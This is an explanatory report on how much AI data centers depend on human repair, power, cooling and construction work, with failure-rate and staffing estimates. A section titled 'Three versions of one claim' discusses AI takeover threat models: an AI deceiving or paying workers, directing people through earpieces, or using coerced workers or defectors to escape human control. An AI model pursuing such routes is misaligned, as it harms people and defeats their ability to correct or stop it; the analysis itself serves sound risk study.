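# Human labor in AI data centers: repair, cooling, power and construction as a limit on autonomous AI

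## What people still do by hand in an AI data center, and why it matters

An AI data center is an industrial building full of computers that train and run artificial intelligence models. Most of the computing happens on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that do a very large number of simple calculations at once. Companies put the GPUs into servers, stack the servers in metal racks and wire the racks together so that thousands of machines can work on a single problem. Most of the rest of the building supplies electricity and removes heat.

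An AI data center depends on two kinds of work. Software operations are tasks that a person or program can do through code, such as monitoring, scheduling jobs, restarting machines and routing work around faults. Physical operations, such as replacing dead parts, repairing pumps and building new halls, require a person on site or a machine that can do the same work. AI systems have begun to take on some software operations, but people still do nearly all the physical ones. Some writers on AI risk find this reassuring. They argue that an AI system that needs electricians to keep running can't harm or ignore them without putting itself at risk. Whether they are right depends on details such as how often parts break and how long a hall can run without cooling.

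### Electricity in, heat out

This section uses an imaginary site with 100,000 GPUs in 12,500 servers, eight to a server, drawing about 150 megawatts (MW). Its proportions come from Colossus, the data center that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) ranked Colossus first in the world in March 2025 and put it at 200,000 AI chips, about 300 MW and $7 billion of hardware. The example site is half that size. A town of 10,000 people uses about 10 MW, according to *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by JLARC, the audit commission of the Virginia legislature, so the example site would use about as much power as a city of 150,000.

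Power arrives on high-voltage lines at a substation, where large transformers step the voltage down. Smaller transformers near the building lower it again, and switchgear (big circuit breakers and their controls) splits the supply among the halls. Operators can open and close many of the breakers from a screen, and sensors track temperatures and faults, but electricians inspect connections, test the protective devices and replace what fails in person. Replacing a large transformer also takes heavy lifting gear.

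The uninterruptible power supply (UPS) comes next. Its batteries carry the load for the few minutes that backup generators need to start, and transfer switches then move the load from the grid to the generators. All this can happen with nobody in the room, but only if somebody has already replaced the ageing batteries, test-run the engines and filled the fuel tanks. Some sites also generate their own electricity. Colossus has a gas turbine plant, and Duke Capital Partners' job notice for the person who runs it, *Director, Power Plant Operations*, lists operators, maintenance technicians, engineers and contractors, as well as round-the-clock work.

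Inside the hall, cables or overhead metal bars carry the current to the racks. Software does more of the work here than in other parts of the data center. A scheduler assigns work to servers, monitoring programs flag faulty machines, and a remote command restarts them or takes them out of service. But a person has to replace a dead GPU or a burnt-out power supply. Switches automatically send data around a broken network link, but the link stays broken until a technician cleans or swaps the optical part at the end of the cable. xAI's advertisement for a *Data Center Operations Technician* in Memphis describes one job that includes monitoring, troubleshooting and repairing servers, as well as installing new ones in the racks.

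Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. In densely packed AI racks, liquid flows through metal plates on top of the chips and absorbs the heat, which a heat exchanger then transfers to a separate loop of water. Pumps send that water to chillers, which are large refrigeration machines, or to towers and outdoor coolers that release the heat into the air. Fans remove the heat that the liquid doesn't absorb. Software adjusts pump speeds, valves and temperatures from minute to minute, but people clean the filters, test the coolant's chemistry, check for leaks and rebuild worn pumps. A data center's power and cooling systems contain hundreds of electrical and mechanical components that people have to replace as they break down, according to JLARC.

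Operators are more cautious about software than this division of labor requires. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Global Data Center Survey 2026*, asked about 600 operators which decisions they would leave to a properly trained AI system. Some 71 percent would let it analyze sensor data and rank alarms, but only 31 percent would let it control settings such as cooling temperatures, even within preset limits, and 16 percent would let it reconfigure mechanical and electrical equipment. Most of these operators run conventional data centers, not the sites of AI companies, and their answers measure trust, which can change faster than machinery. AI could therefore take over a good part of today's control-room work without robots, so that work shouldn't count as evidence that AI needs human physical labor.

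### A small crew for a very expensive building

Few people work in a finished data center. Company representatives told JLARC that a typical 250,000-square-foot data center has around 50 full-time workers. About half are direct employees (facility managers, engineers, data technicians and maintenance staff), and the rest are contract workers such as electricians, pipefitters and security guards. That is one worker for every 5,000 square feet, compared with one for every 650 in some distribution warehouses. A George Mason University policy brief (2026) repeats the figure and calls a finished data center "deliberately low-labor".

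A data center with 50 employees has far fewer people on site at any one time. A week has 168 hours, so covering one post day and night takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five after allowing for holidays and illness. If all 50 worked shifts, about ten would be on site at any moment. There would be fewer at night, because managers and many contractors work days. *How to Build a Data Center Workforce for 24/7 Operations*, by the recruitment firm Alpha Apex Group, puts the minimum at two to four technicians per shift in facilities built for high reliability. This is only a recruiter's impression, but it is consistent with these staffing estimates.

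Staff per megawatt is a better measure for AI sites, which use more power per square foot. Virginia had over 8,000 full-time data center jobs in fiscal 2023, including contractors, and JLARC put the state's data centers at roughly 5,050 MW, which gives about 1.6 jobs per MW. Announcements for new AI sites suggest fewer jobs per MW. Built In's careers guide, *How to Land a Six-Figure Data Center Job*, collects several, including two for Stargate, the building program of OpenAI and its partners. Louisiana Economic Development, a state agency, gives the numbers for Hyperion, Meta's largest training cluster, in *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*.

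| Site | Power | Permanent jobs | Jobs per MW | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Virginia data centers | 5,050 MW | over 8,000 | 1.6 | JLARC |
| Stargate, Wisconsin | 1,000 MW | 1,000 | 1.0 | Built In |
| Stargate, Abilene, Texas | 1,000 MW | 100 to 1,000 | 0.1 to 1.0 | Built In |
| Google, Kansas City | 500 MW | 200 | 0.4 | Built In |
| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | 5,000 MW (computing equipment only) | 1,000 | 0.2 | Louisiana Economic Development |

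Only the Virginia row describes people already at work. The others are mostly promises and projections, often from companies and officials with a stake in the project, and there is no common rule for counting contractors. Abilene shows how unreliable such numbers are. Gizmodo's *OpenAI's $100 Billion Stargate Data Center in Texas* gave an early figure of 57 permanent jobs, well below the bottom of the later range. Pitcock (2026), a senior vice president of the cloud company Oracle, claimed in *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs* that a site typically employs more than a thousand people as it grows. Analysts with less of a commercial stake give lower figures. Lightcast's *Data Centers and the Local Workforce* (2026) found 50 to 400 permanent staff across several economic reports, and Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, cites an analysis that gives AI data centers 15 to 300.

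The Hyperion ratio would give the example site 30 workers, and the Virginia ratio would give it 240. Thirty seems low, since it would fill only six posts around the clock, including security guards. But even with 240, each worker would be responsible for more than 400 GPUs.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that each gigawatt (1,000 MW) of server power typically costs $44 billion, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Investment at Hyperion is more than $50 million per permanent job. The analysis that Information Age cites estimates $33 million per job for a large and efficient AI site. Data center workers in Virginia earn about $100,000 a year on average, according to JLARC, which is 0.3 percent of that $33 million. So an owner would save very little in wages by replacing technicians with robots. Faster repair and the difficulty of finding technicians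 are better reasons to use robots.

Staffing these jobs seems to be getting harder. Donnellan and colleagues found that 53 percent of operators had difficulty filling vacancies in 2026, up from 46 percent a year earlier. The share with a gap in electrical skills has risen by 13 percentage points since 2023, to 38 percent. Uptime Institute's *Staffing crisis persists as colos struggle to retain junior operators* (2025) reports that turnover is worst among junior and mid-level operations staff, especially at colocation companies, which rent out space for other firms' computers. An AI data center depends on a few dozen or a few hundred people whom its owner would struggle to replace quickly.

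### Three versions of one claim

This work bears on the claim that if AI systems need people's physical labor to keep running, they cannot safely do without human consent. People who defend or dispute this claim often have different dangers in mind, and the evidence that would settle it depends on which danger they mean.

If every human died, the power plants would stop and the servers with them, so an AI system that wanted to keep running would have reason to keep people alive. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate about when this protection might end, between Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*. Cotra uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for AI systems joined to factories, mines, chip plants and robots that could maintain themselves and keep multiplying without human labor.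 In her view, an AI that set out to kill everyone would seem to need this self-sufficiency. Data center technicians do a tiny part of the work it would have to replace, which also includes the work of miners, chip makers and power plant crews. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people.

A second hope is that the same dependence protects against loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. That requires much more, because workers would have to know that something was wrong, agree to stop work, and hold out longer than the machines could run without them. An AI system could also pay or deceive people to get their labor. A technician who replaces a part to fill a work order may not know whether a manager or a program wrote it. Cotra and Lee discuss a more extreme case in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an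 AI tells them what to do with their hands. Lee thinks this would become possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, though he doubts that people would put up with it. People would then have lost control even though AI still depended on their labor and would lose everything if they went extinct.

Cotra points out that once AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors could be enough for a takeover. The crew of a single data center is already that small, though the whole supply chain still needs far more people.

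The most modest claim is that the need for human labor only slows AI down. Building each new data hall takes far more electricians and pipefitters than the finished building will employ, and a shortage of either delays the next expansion. This could well be true even if both of the stronger claims are false. The delay would give people more time, but its value would depend on how they used it.

### Judging a task

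"Physical work" is too broad a category to test any of this. It includes both changing a filter and rebuilding a substation, and a strike by the people who do the first would have very different effects from a strike by the people who do the second. For each task, we therefore need to know how often it comes up, how soon its absence would cause problems, who does it now, and what automation anyone has demonstrated, preferably in a working data center rather than only in a lab.

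How much leverage a repair gives people over a site depends on both how often it is needed and how long it can wait. An essential repair needed once in ten years gives them little in any given month, and so does a daily repair that the site can put off for a year. It also matters who does the work, because a site's own technicians, a manufacturer's specialists and a utility's line crew have different employers and would need different reasons to refuse. Automation reduces the site's dependence on people only where it covers the whole job. A robot that can plug in a cable but can't find out which cable has failed still needs software or a person to tell it, and a robot that breaks down needs repair too.

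How soon a data center suffers without workers depends mostly on whether it loses capacity gradually or suddenly. In a gradual loss, each failure removes a little capacity. One dead server is 0.008 percent of the example site. If ten servers failed each day (an invented rate, used only to show the scale) and nobody repaired or replaced them, the site would still have 97.6 percent of its servers after a month, and software could keep assigning work to those. In a sudden loss, one failure can stop a hall or the whole site. When the coolant stops flowing, or the UPS fails while the grid is down, thousands of working servers can shut down within minutes.

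## Counting how often the hardware fails

The figure of ten dead servers a day was invented. Real rates come mostly from companies that train large models, because a big training run exposes nearly every serious fault in the machines it uses. Each GPU in the run computes its share of a step and then waits for results from the others, so when one server fails, thousands of healthy ones stop too. Operators log each stop as an interruption and look for its cause. Many interruptions end without anyone touching the hardware, so the number of interruptions is only a starting point for estimating the number of repairs.

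### What stopped a training job at Meta

The most detailed recent count comes from Meta. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs, a third of the number at the example site. The job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. With eight GPUs per server, that is about nine interruptions a day, or one every two and a half hours. The job still spent 95 to 97 percent of its time on useful training. The engineers sorted 678 interruptions by cause, about ten weeks' worth at nine a day.

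| Cause of interruption | Count | Share | Names a physical part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory on the GPU | 155 | 22.9% | Yes |
| PCIe devices | 122 | 18.0% | Yes |
| Communication timeouts | 61 | 9.0% | No |
| Faulty GPU computation | 50 | 7.4% | Yes |
| Software bugs | 48 | 7.1% | No |
| Host maintenance | 42 | 6.2% | No |
| Operating system kernel faults | 39 | 5.8% | No |
| System reboots | 38 | 5.6% | No |
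| Numerical errors and silent data corruption | 37 | 5.5% | No |
| Network switches and cables | 36 | 5.3% | Yes |
| Solid-state drives | 30 | 4.4% | Yes |
| Other parts (server memory, cooling, sensors and so on) | 13 | 1.9% | Yes |
| Unknown | 7 | 1.0% | No |

PCIe connects GPUs, drives and network cards to the rest of the server. Salpekar and colleagues class 78 percent of the interruptions as hardware-related, but the rows that name a physical part add up to only 60 percent (406 of 678). The larger figure must include some rows that describe a symptom where the hardware is probably at fault, such as silent data corruption, in which a chip produces wrong numbers without reporting an error.

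Cooling caused only two of the 678 interruptions, and the table has no row for power. Ten weeks is too short to learn how often a pump or transformer fails, so these numbers reflect the gradual loss of servers and are almost no use for estimating how often a hall is lost suddenly.

The causes also change quickly. Faulty GPU computation was the biggest cause until Meta's engineers fixed particular failure modes and began isolating malfunctioning GPUs more aggressively. It then fell to fourth, and memory became the biggest. PCIe faults had been negligible in the previous version of the job. Meta's older Llama 3 run had a higher overall rate of interruptions. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a paper by Lablup, a Korean company that makes software for managing GPU clusters, reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs. That is about 3.8 per 1,000 servers per day, so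 Meta's rate seems to have fallen by about 40 percent between the two jobs.

### Twenty-nine interruptions a day, or eighty

The example site has 12,500 servers. At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers, it would have about 29 a day, or one every 50 minutes. But Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, which is 80 a day. Size alone can't explain the gap, because if servers fail independently, the rate per server should be the same in a cluster of any size. Here it nearly triples, from 2.3 to 6.4 per 1,000.

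The paper gives no reason for this. It calls the 18 minutes an estimate in one place and production data in another. Meta's own test on 98,000 GPUs could not have settled the question, because the engineers ran it only once, briefly, and deliberately shut down part of the cluster to see how training recovered.

The number may come from an earlier Meta paper. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 11 months of records from two clusters of an older GPU, the A100. The larger cluster, with 16,000 GPUs, had 6.50 failures per 1,000 servers per day. From this rate, the paper projected that a job on 131,072 GPUs would fail every 0.23 hours. Scaled to 100,000 GPUs, that is one failure every 18 minutes. Neither paper mentions the connection, which is inferred here from the matching numbers. If the inference is right,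 the figure of 80 a day describes older chips in a research cluster, and 29 a day is the better guide to a site that mostly runs large training jobs.

The higher figure could still be correct for a different reason. A very large cluster needs extra layers of network switches, and Meta's 98,000 GPUs were spread over four buildings. That means more parts per GPU that can fail.

The rate also differed between Meta's two research clusters, although they followed the same design. The smaller one had only 2.34 failures per 1,000 servers per day. Kokolis and colleagues suspect that heavier workloads wore out the GPUs in the larger one faster. Within the larger cluster, the 30-day average ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5, which would mean 31 to 219 failures a day at the example site. A driver bug was the main cause of failures in late 2023, and a few servers with bad network links caused a spike in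 the summer of 2024. Some of the increases occurred only because new health checks caught faults that had previously gone unnoticed.

Newer chips fail at a rate within the same range. Lablup recorded 17 failures in 55 days on 63 servers with NVIDIA's B200 GPUs, or 4.9 per 1,000 servers per day. With so few failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 3 and 8.

| Cluster | GPUs | Failures or interruptions per 1,000 servers per day | Same rate at the example site |
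|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 (Lablup) | 16,384 | 3.8 | 47 a day |
| Meta, larger research cluster (Kokolis and colleagues) | 16,000 | 6.5 | 81 a day |
| Meta, smaller research cluster (Kokolis and colleagues) | 8,000 | 2.3 | 29 a day |
| Meta, recurring job (Salpekar and colleagues) | 32,000 | 2.3 | 29 a day |
| B200 cluster (Lablup) | 504 | 4.9 | 61 a day |

The rows measure slightly different things. For example, Lablup's 17 events include servers that had only become slow, while Meta's research figures cover only jobs on more than 128 GPUs. All five clusters use servers with eight GPUs. The rates may not apply to NVIDIA's GB200 systems, which connect 72 GPUs in one rack, because a single fault there could affect more GPUs.

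### From interruptions to hand repairs

A fault needs a hand repair if it clears only when someone or something touches the hardware. If every interruption in the rows that name a part needed a hand repair, the example site would need 17 a day at the lower rate (60 percent of 29) and 48 at the higher. The true number is probably well below either figure, because a part with a fault doesn't always need replacing.

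Some of Meta's PCIe interruptions came from a bug in the firmware (built-in software) of solid-state drives, which prevented the drives from writing data. A firmware update can fix a bug like that without anyone replacing the drive. Salpekar and colleagues don't say how many interruptions it caused.

Memory errors matter more because they are the largest group. A cosmic ray or a worn-out chip can cause one. Kim, Kim and Kim (2026) explain in *Leto* that a modern GPU can often confine a memory error to the program that ran into it. That program crashes and the GPU stops using the damaged area, but the rest of its memory still works and a new program can start right away. If every memory interruption at Meta had ended this way, the share of interruptions that might need a hand repair would fall from 60 to 37 percent, which would lower the estimate from 17–48 repairs a day to 11–30.

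*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that restarting on the same hardware solved 22.7 percent of failures in 19 jobs, each on at least 9,600 GPUs. Kim and colleagues also cite a study by He and colleagues (2023) on 256 GPUs, in which the share was 73 percent. The methods may explain part of the difference. ByteDance's software removes a machine immediately if a check points clearly to it, and tries a plain restart only when further tests find nothing wrong. Some of the removed machines might also have recovered after a restart.

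Both percentages cover all failures, including software crashes, and a restart is more likely to fix a crash than a broken part. Subtracting these percentages from the component faults therefore probably removes too many. The subtraction leaves 13 to 37 hand repairs a day with ByteDance's percentage and 5 to 13 with the other.

In Lablup's records too, software could have made the first attempt at fixing ten of the 17 failures. Each of the ten came with an error code from the GPU driver, and NVIDIA's recommended first response was to restart the program for two of them, reset the GPU for six and reboot the server for two. A GPU that keeps failing after several resets will still need a technician.

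A server removed from a job isn't necessarily broken. In one case at ByteDance, an evaluation hung and the software removed six machines it had linked to the problem. After several days of stress tests, engineers found defects in two of them. The same symptom can also have different causes. Of 62 crashes from illegal memory access in ByteDance's large jobs over one month, 41 came from users' code and 21 from the infrastructure.

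A few faulty servers can also cause a large share of the failures, so repairing one could prevent many later interruptions. Meta traced its 37 interruptions from numerical errors and silent corruption to seven servers. Each investigation took engineers several hours to several days, but it was diagnostic work with software that an AI system could in principle take over. At Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job.

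There is little direct evidence on how many parts people replace. The best comes from Meta's two research clusters, where technicians swapped GPUs about three times as often in the larger cluster as in the smaller one. The failure rates differed by a similar factor, 2.8. So interruptions seem a reasonable guide to which of two sites needs more repairs, though they overstate the number of repairs at both.

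### Faults that don't stop a training run

The 17 to 48 repairs are an upper limit only for faults that interrupt training. A data center also has storage machines, spare servers and switches on other networks that can break without stopping the job. Many servers have more fans and power supplies than they need, so a server keeps running when one fails, but somebody eventually has to replace the failed part.

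Failure counts also miss slow hardware. *MCCL* (Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues, 2026) describes "gray failures", in which a part keeps working but performs badly, for example because it overheats or an optical link decays. The training run continues at the pace of its slowest part, and no alarm goes off. Lablup's operators repeatedly excluded two slow servers, which they noticed only by comparing the speed of different training sessions. Some gray failures are network congestion that passes without a repair, but others need someone to clean a connector or replace a part.

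Broader counts of hardware failure give a rough check on the range. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which 2 to 5 percent of servers had a hardware failure each month. At the example site that would be 250 to 625 servers a month, or about 8 to 21 a day. If each fault hits a different server, Meta's component faults would affect about 4 percent of servers a month at the lower rate and about 12 percent at the higher rate. The 2 to 5 percent figure therefore favors the lower end of the range, although a server that fails twice in a month counts only once in that figure.

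The Chinese phone maker vivo reports a much larger change over time. vivo AI Lab's *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) says the daily hardware failure rate fell from 2 percent to 0.1 percent after engineers dealt with recurring faults such as memory errors. It doesn't specify whether these are percentages of servers or of GPUs. Servers seem more likely, because vivo also completed a 139-hour training run on 2,048 GPUs without an interruption. A daily rate of 0.1 percent would mean about twelve failures during that run if it applied to GPUs, but only one or two if it applied to servers, assuming eight GPUs per server.

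On that reading, the example site would have 12 or 13 failures a day at vivo's lower rate, compared with 17 from Meta's data. But vivo found that machines that had failed before were more likely to fail again, even after repair, and kept them out of large training runs. Failure rates from such runs can therefore be lower than the rate for all the machines a company owns.

### How many technicians this takes

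None of these sources gives repair times, so this staffing estimate rests on assumptions. If each hand repair takes two hours of a technician's time, including finding, fixing and testing the server, 17 repairs a day would take 34 hours and 48 would take 96. If a technician completes six hours of such work in an eight-hour shift, a data center running three shifts a day would need about two technicians per shift at the low end and five or six at the high end.

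| Time per repair | Technicians per shift, 17 repairs a day | Technicians per shift, 48 repairs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| 2 hours | 1.9 | 5.3 |
| 4 hours | 3.8 | 10.7 |

Since staffing one post around the clock takes about five employees, the two-hour assumption implies a repair staff of roughly 10 to 27 people for 100,000 GPUs. That is consistent with the earlier estimate of 30 to 240 workers for the whole site, and it leaves out the people who look after cooling, power and security. If many faults clear with a reset or restart, the repair staff could be smaller.

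A new site would need more people at first. If 2 percent of the example site's servers failed every day, as may have happened in vivo's early period, it would have 250 failures a day. If each failure needed two hours of work by hand, the site would need 28 technicians on every shift to keep up.

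## Keeping a run going around broken hardware

A broken server may wait days for a technician, but the training run it interrupted can resume within minutes. Software replaces the broken server with a spare, a working server that the site holds in reserve. How urgently a site needs its repair staff therefore depends on how well this software works and how many servers the site can do without.

### From fault to restart

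A long training run regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model and everything else the software needs to continue from that point. To recover from a server failure, the software usually detects the fault, finds the server responsible, removes it from the job, adds a spare, loads the last checkpoint and resumes training.

Detecting a fault is easy if a program crashes or a GPU reports an error. It is harder if the job hangs, because then every GPU is waiting for data from another one, and thousands of healthy machines look as stuck as the broken one. Salpekar and colleagues describe how Meta finds the faulty machine. Every 5 to 20 seconds, a program collects records of which GPUs have joined each exchange of data. It works out which GPU is waiting for which, and follows the chain to the one holding up the rest. The analysis takes less than five seconds, even for 32,000 GPUs.

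Meta's engineers tested this program by deliberately causing about 1,500 failures. It picked the right server 97.8 percent of the time, and otherwise gave a short list that included the right one. All of these failures were hangs in jobs with only hundreds of GPUs, so the program may do worse on other faults or in a much larger cluster. When a job slows down without hanging, the program looks for GPUs that are always the last to join an exchange. Ordinary health checks often miss slow machines because the machines still compute correctly, according to *GUARD*, a paper on slow servers in large training clusters.

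A software command is enough to remove a server from the job, but replacing it can take longer. Meta's system originally returned all the job's GPUs to its internal cloud and requested a new set, which could take five minutes. Engineers avoided most of this delay by keeping a few GPUs on standby. The GPUs then have to reopen their connections to each other, which took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first training step after a restart can also take several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds, partly because the software has to compile code and load data again.

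Loading the checkpoint can also be slow, and took 33 minutes on average at Lablup's 504-GPU cluster. Kim and colleagues recovered a 64-GPU job in 88 seconds by keeping checkpoints in memory and having a partly started replacement ready. Repeating the work done since the last checkpoint took 53 of those seconds.

In Lablup's records, this kind of automation failed more often than it worked. Lablup's software restarted failed jobs after about ten minutes and kept retrying, but only four of the 12 series of attempts in 73 days got training going again. Most of the others failed because of software or network problems that a restart couldn't fix, and one job failed 30 times in a row. The median downtime was 1.9 hours when automatic restarts worked and 3.3 hours when people restarted the job, though this compares only four automatic recoveries with 17 manual ones. Some manual recoveries took much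 longer, up to 53 hours, because the failure happened at night or on a weekend.

One of Lablup's long delays happened because nobody had renewed the GPU software licenses after a hardware replacement. The affected servers couldn't rejoin the cluster, and restarts failed for hours. The cluster also had only three spares, which were often in use for other work. To run without people, a site would need more spares and could not rely on licenses that expire.

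### Restarting a twelfth of the cluster

In a standard training run, one failed server forces every GPU to stop and restart. At 100,000 GPUs, Meta's engineers could not get this restart below about ten minutes. If a server fails every 18 minutes, only eight of those minutes are left for training:

8 / 18 = 44 percent

Meta addresses hardware failures with a training method called Fault Tolerant Hybrid-Shared Data Parallelism (FT-HSDP). It divides the cluster into replicas, groups of thousands of GPUs that each hold a complete copy of the model and train on a different share of the data. After each step, the replicas combine their gradients, the changes to the model that each calculated from its own data. When a server fails, only its replica restarts, and the others keep training.

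For this to work, the other replicas have to drop the failed one without restarting. NVIDIA's standard communication software fixes the list of participants at the start, so Meta wrote its own program to exchange data between replicas. CPUs track which replicas are working, and the GPUs only move and add up the data.

The restarted replica then catches up by copying the current model from a healthy replica while the others train the next step. At the end of that step, it submits a gradient of zero. This doesn't change the total, so every replica applies the same update and ends up with the same model.

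Meta divided the 98,000 GPUs in its test into 12 replicas. When the engineers shut down one replica, the other 11 stalled for about three minutes, then for about another 100 seconds when it came back. Salpekar and colleagues count three minutes of stalling for the whole cycle, but the two stalls add up to almost five. Their total seems to leave out two 45-second delays, one caused by a bug and the other by a system that prevents sudden changes in power use. The engineers had found solutions for both but had not yet repeated the test at full scale.

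The failed replica still needs ten minutes to recover. If everything stops for three of them and 11 of the 12 replicas train for the other seven, effective training time is

(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80 percent

With the stalls that Meta measured, it would be about 72 percent. Both results also depend on the failure rate. The 18-minute figure probably comes from Meta's older A100 clusters. *HardwareDx*, a Google paper (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026), gives 15 to 18 minutes and cites the study of those clusters as one source. At the lower rate of one interruption every 50 minutes, a standard restart would waste much less time.

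| Time between failures | Standard restart | FT-HSDP, three-minute stall | FT-HSDP, stalls as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 minutes | 44% | 80% | 72% |
| 50 minutes | 80% | 93% | 90% |

When replicas drop out, the amount of data in each step changes, which might harm the model. Meta tested this on only 256 GPUs, with much smaller models. Training fluctuated more when replicas were missing, but the final results were about as good as without failures, even when three replicas were gone for 4,000 steps at a time.

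FT-HSDP still needs a working server to replace each broken one. Twelve replicas of the size Meta used would use 12,288 of the example site's 12,500 servers, leaving 212 as spares. If nobody repaired anything, the spares would last about 12 days at 17 permanent losses a day, and four days at 48. The site could then break up one replica and use its 1,024 servers as spares while the other 11 continued. These would last another two months at the lower rate and three weeks at the higher one.

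Normal repairs can also keep many servers out of service. *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (Kulkarni, Yang et al., 2026), a paper mostly by Meta engineers, analyzed 72,550 repair tickets from one AI platform over four years. Simple tickets took 5.5 days on average to resolve. If every repair at the example site took that long, 94 servers would be out of service at any time at the lower rate and 264 at the higher rate, more than the site's 212 spares. So a site with a full repair staff already has to run for days without its broken servers.

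### Faults that engineers still have to track down

Handling silent data corruption is harder to automate because no alarm identifies the faulty server or even shows that hardware is the cause. Meta's engineers traced such errors to seven faulty servers, and each investigation took hours to days. In one case, 32 neighboring parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped to huge values, and the engineers used the parameters' position to find the server that held them. They also built a tool that runs the same training twice on a server and compares the results, which should be identical if the machine is healthy.

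The Chinese internet company ByteDance had similar trouble. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ten training runs that started from the same checkpoint. At least six showed sudden jumps in error, each at a different point, while others ran normally. Engineers usually suspect the software first in such cases and can spend weeks looking for a bug that doesn't exist.

The usual stress tests missed more than 60 percent of ByteDance's defective GPUs. Some GPUs produce wrong results only with particular data, and even then rarely. When engineers reran the exact computations that had caused errors, the worst GPU gave a wrong result every time, and the least faulty one did so about once in 100 million attempts.

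ByteDance now automates much of the search. Its software gives two halves of the cluster the same data and compares their results bit for bit, which narrows the problem to one group of machines. It then compares that group with a healthy one to find the bad GPU. Zheng and colleagues report 40 incidents handled this way and say diagnosis fell from days to under an hour, though they also say the first comparison can take hours. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, by Lei, Zheng and colleagues, describes another system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that looks for corruption while training is running.

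These systems follow fixed procedures that people wrote, but AI has also begun to do some of the diagnosis. At Google, Wen and colleagues use a neural network to estimate which of a server's more than 100 replaceable parts are faulty, from test results and a map of how the parts connect. The system then gives a technician instructions, such as taking a part out and plugging it back in, or swapping it. If several attempts fail, an expert technician takes over.

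Google tested the network in working data centers against its older system of hand-written rules. On servers with NVIDIA's H100 GPUs, automatic diagnosis covered 93.9 percent of cases, up from 83.1 percent. On servers with TPUs, Google's own AI chips, coverage rose from 72.9 to 82.8 percent. Average repair time fell by 18 percent for the GPU servers and 16 percent for the TPU servers, although the GPU result comes from only 225 repair periods and is fairly uncertain. For most faults at Google, software therefore already chooses the repair and a technician carries it out.

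There is less evidence about AI agents based on large language models, which could investigate unfamiliar problems instead of choosing from a list of parts. *ARGUS* (2026) describes a monitoring system for clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs that spots problems automatically but still relies on engineers to confirm the cause. Its developers are experimenting with AI agents and report that, in early use, diagnosis takes minutes instead of tens of minutes. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) analyzed 5,000 attempts by AI agents to diagnose faults in online software services, not GPU hardware. The agents often found the right location but couldn't reconstruct how the fault had spread. An add-on that targeted their common mistakes improved their accuracy by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points, so some of this weakness seems easy to fix.

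The most difficult cases involve several systems at once. Almost half of the tickets that Kulkarni and colleagues studied involved more than one of hardware, firmware, diagnostic programs and repair-scheduling programs. Tickets that involved all four took 36.5 days on average. Automation can also make things worse, for example when two programs try to fix the same server in conflicting ways. Kulkarni and colleagues cite a study of cloud outages in which automated responses caused about 30 percent of the failures that spread from one system to another. An AI system without human help would have to deal with these failures too.

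### A year without repairs

Suppose that all repairs stop and that each working server has the same small chance, r, of breaking permanently on any given day. The share of servers still working after t days is

S(t) = exp(−rt)

The rate r is the number of permanent losses on the first day divided by the number of servers. With 17 losses among 12,500 servers, r is 0.00136. After 365 days, rt is 0.496 and S is 0.61, so about 60 percent of the servers would still work. Daily losses fall from 17 at the start to about ten after a year because fewer servers are left to fail.

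The next table repeats the calculation for 48 losses a day and for five, which is the lowest estimate of how many faults a day need repair by hand rather than a restart.

| Time without repairs | 5 losses a day at first | 17 losses a day at first | 48 losses a day at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 99% | 96% | 89% |
| 6 months | 93% | 78% | 50% |
| 1 year | 86% | 61% | 25% |
| 2 years | 75% | 37% | 6% |

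A strike by the technicians who repair servers would therefore have little effect at first. After a month, the site would have lost 1 to 11 percent of its computing capacity. After a year the loss would be serious, but the site could still fill seven of Meta's 12 replicas at the middle rate and three at the highest. An AI system that needed only to keep itself running could probably manage with far less than that, but one that needed to keep up with well-maintained competitors would run short of capacity much sooner.

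The formula leaves out sudden losses from cooling and power failures. It also counts every loss as permanent and complete, which is too pessimistic. Many faults clear after a restart or reset, and a server with one dead GPU may still have seven good ones. If each fault removed only one GPU and software could keep using the rest of the server, the site would still have 94 percent of its GPUs working after a year at 17 faults a day, and 84 percent at 48.

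Whether software can keep a run going around broken hardware depends on the fault and the work. Wen and colleagues say that a failed part normally takes the whole machine out of service. But Li and colleagues describe a system at the Chinese company Huawei that keeps serving a model to users after losing a single chip, even permanently. It moves unfinished requests to other chips and rebuilds the connections without the failed chip. On 80 chips, this took 10.2 seconds, compared with 83.1 seconds for a full restart.

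The model in that test consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each piece of text. If a failed chip held the only copy of some experts, the system can load them onto another chip or keep running without them. Losing one in 32 experts barely affected the model's accuracy. However, Huawei's system handles only one failed chip at a time, and repeated failures without repairs would eventually remove too many experts for the model to stay accurate.

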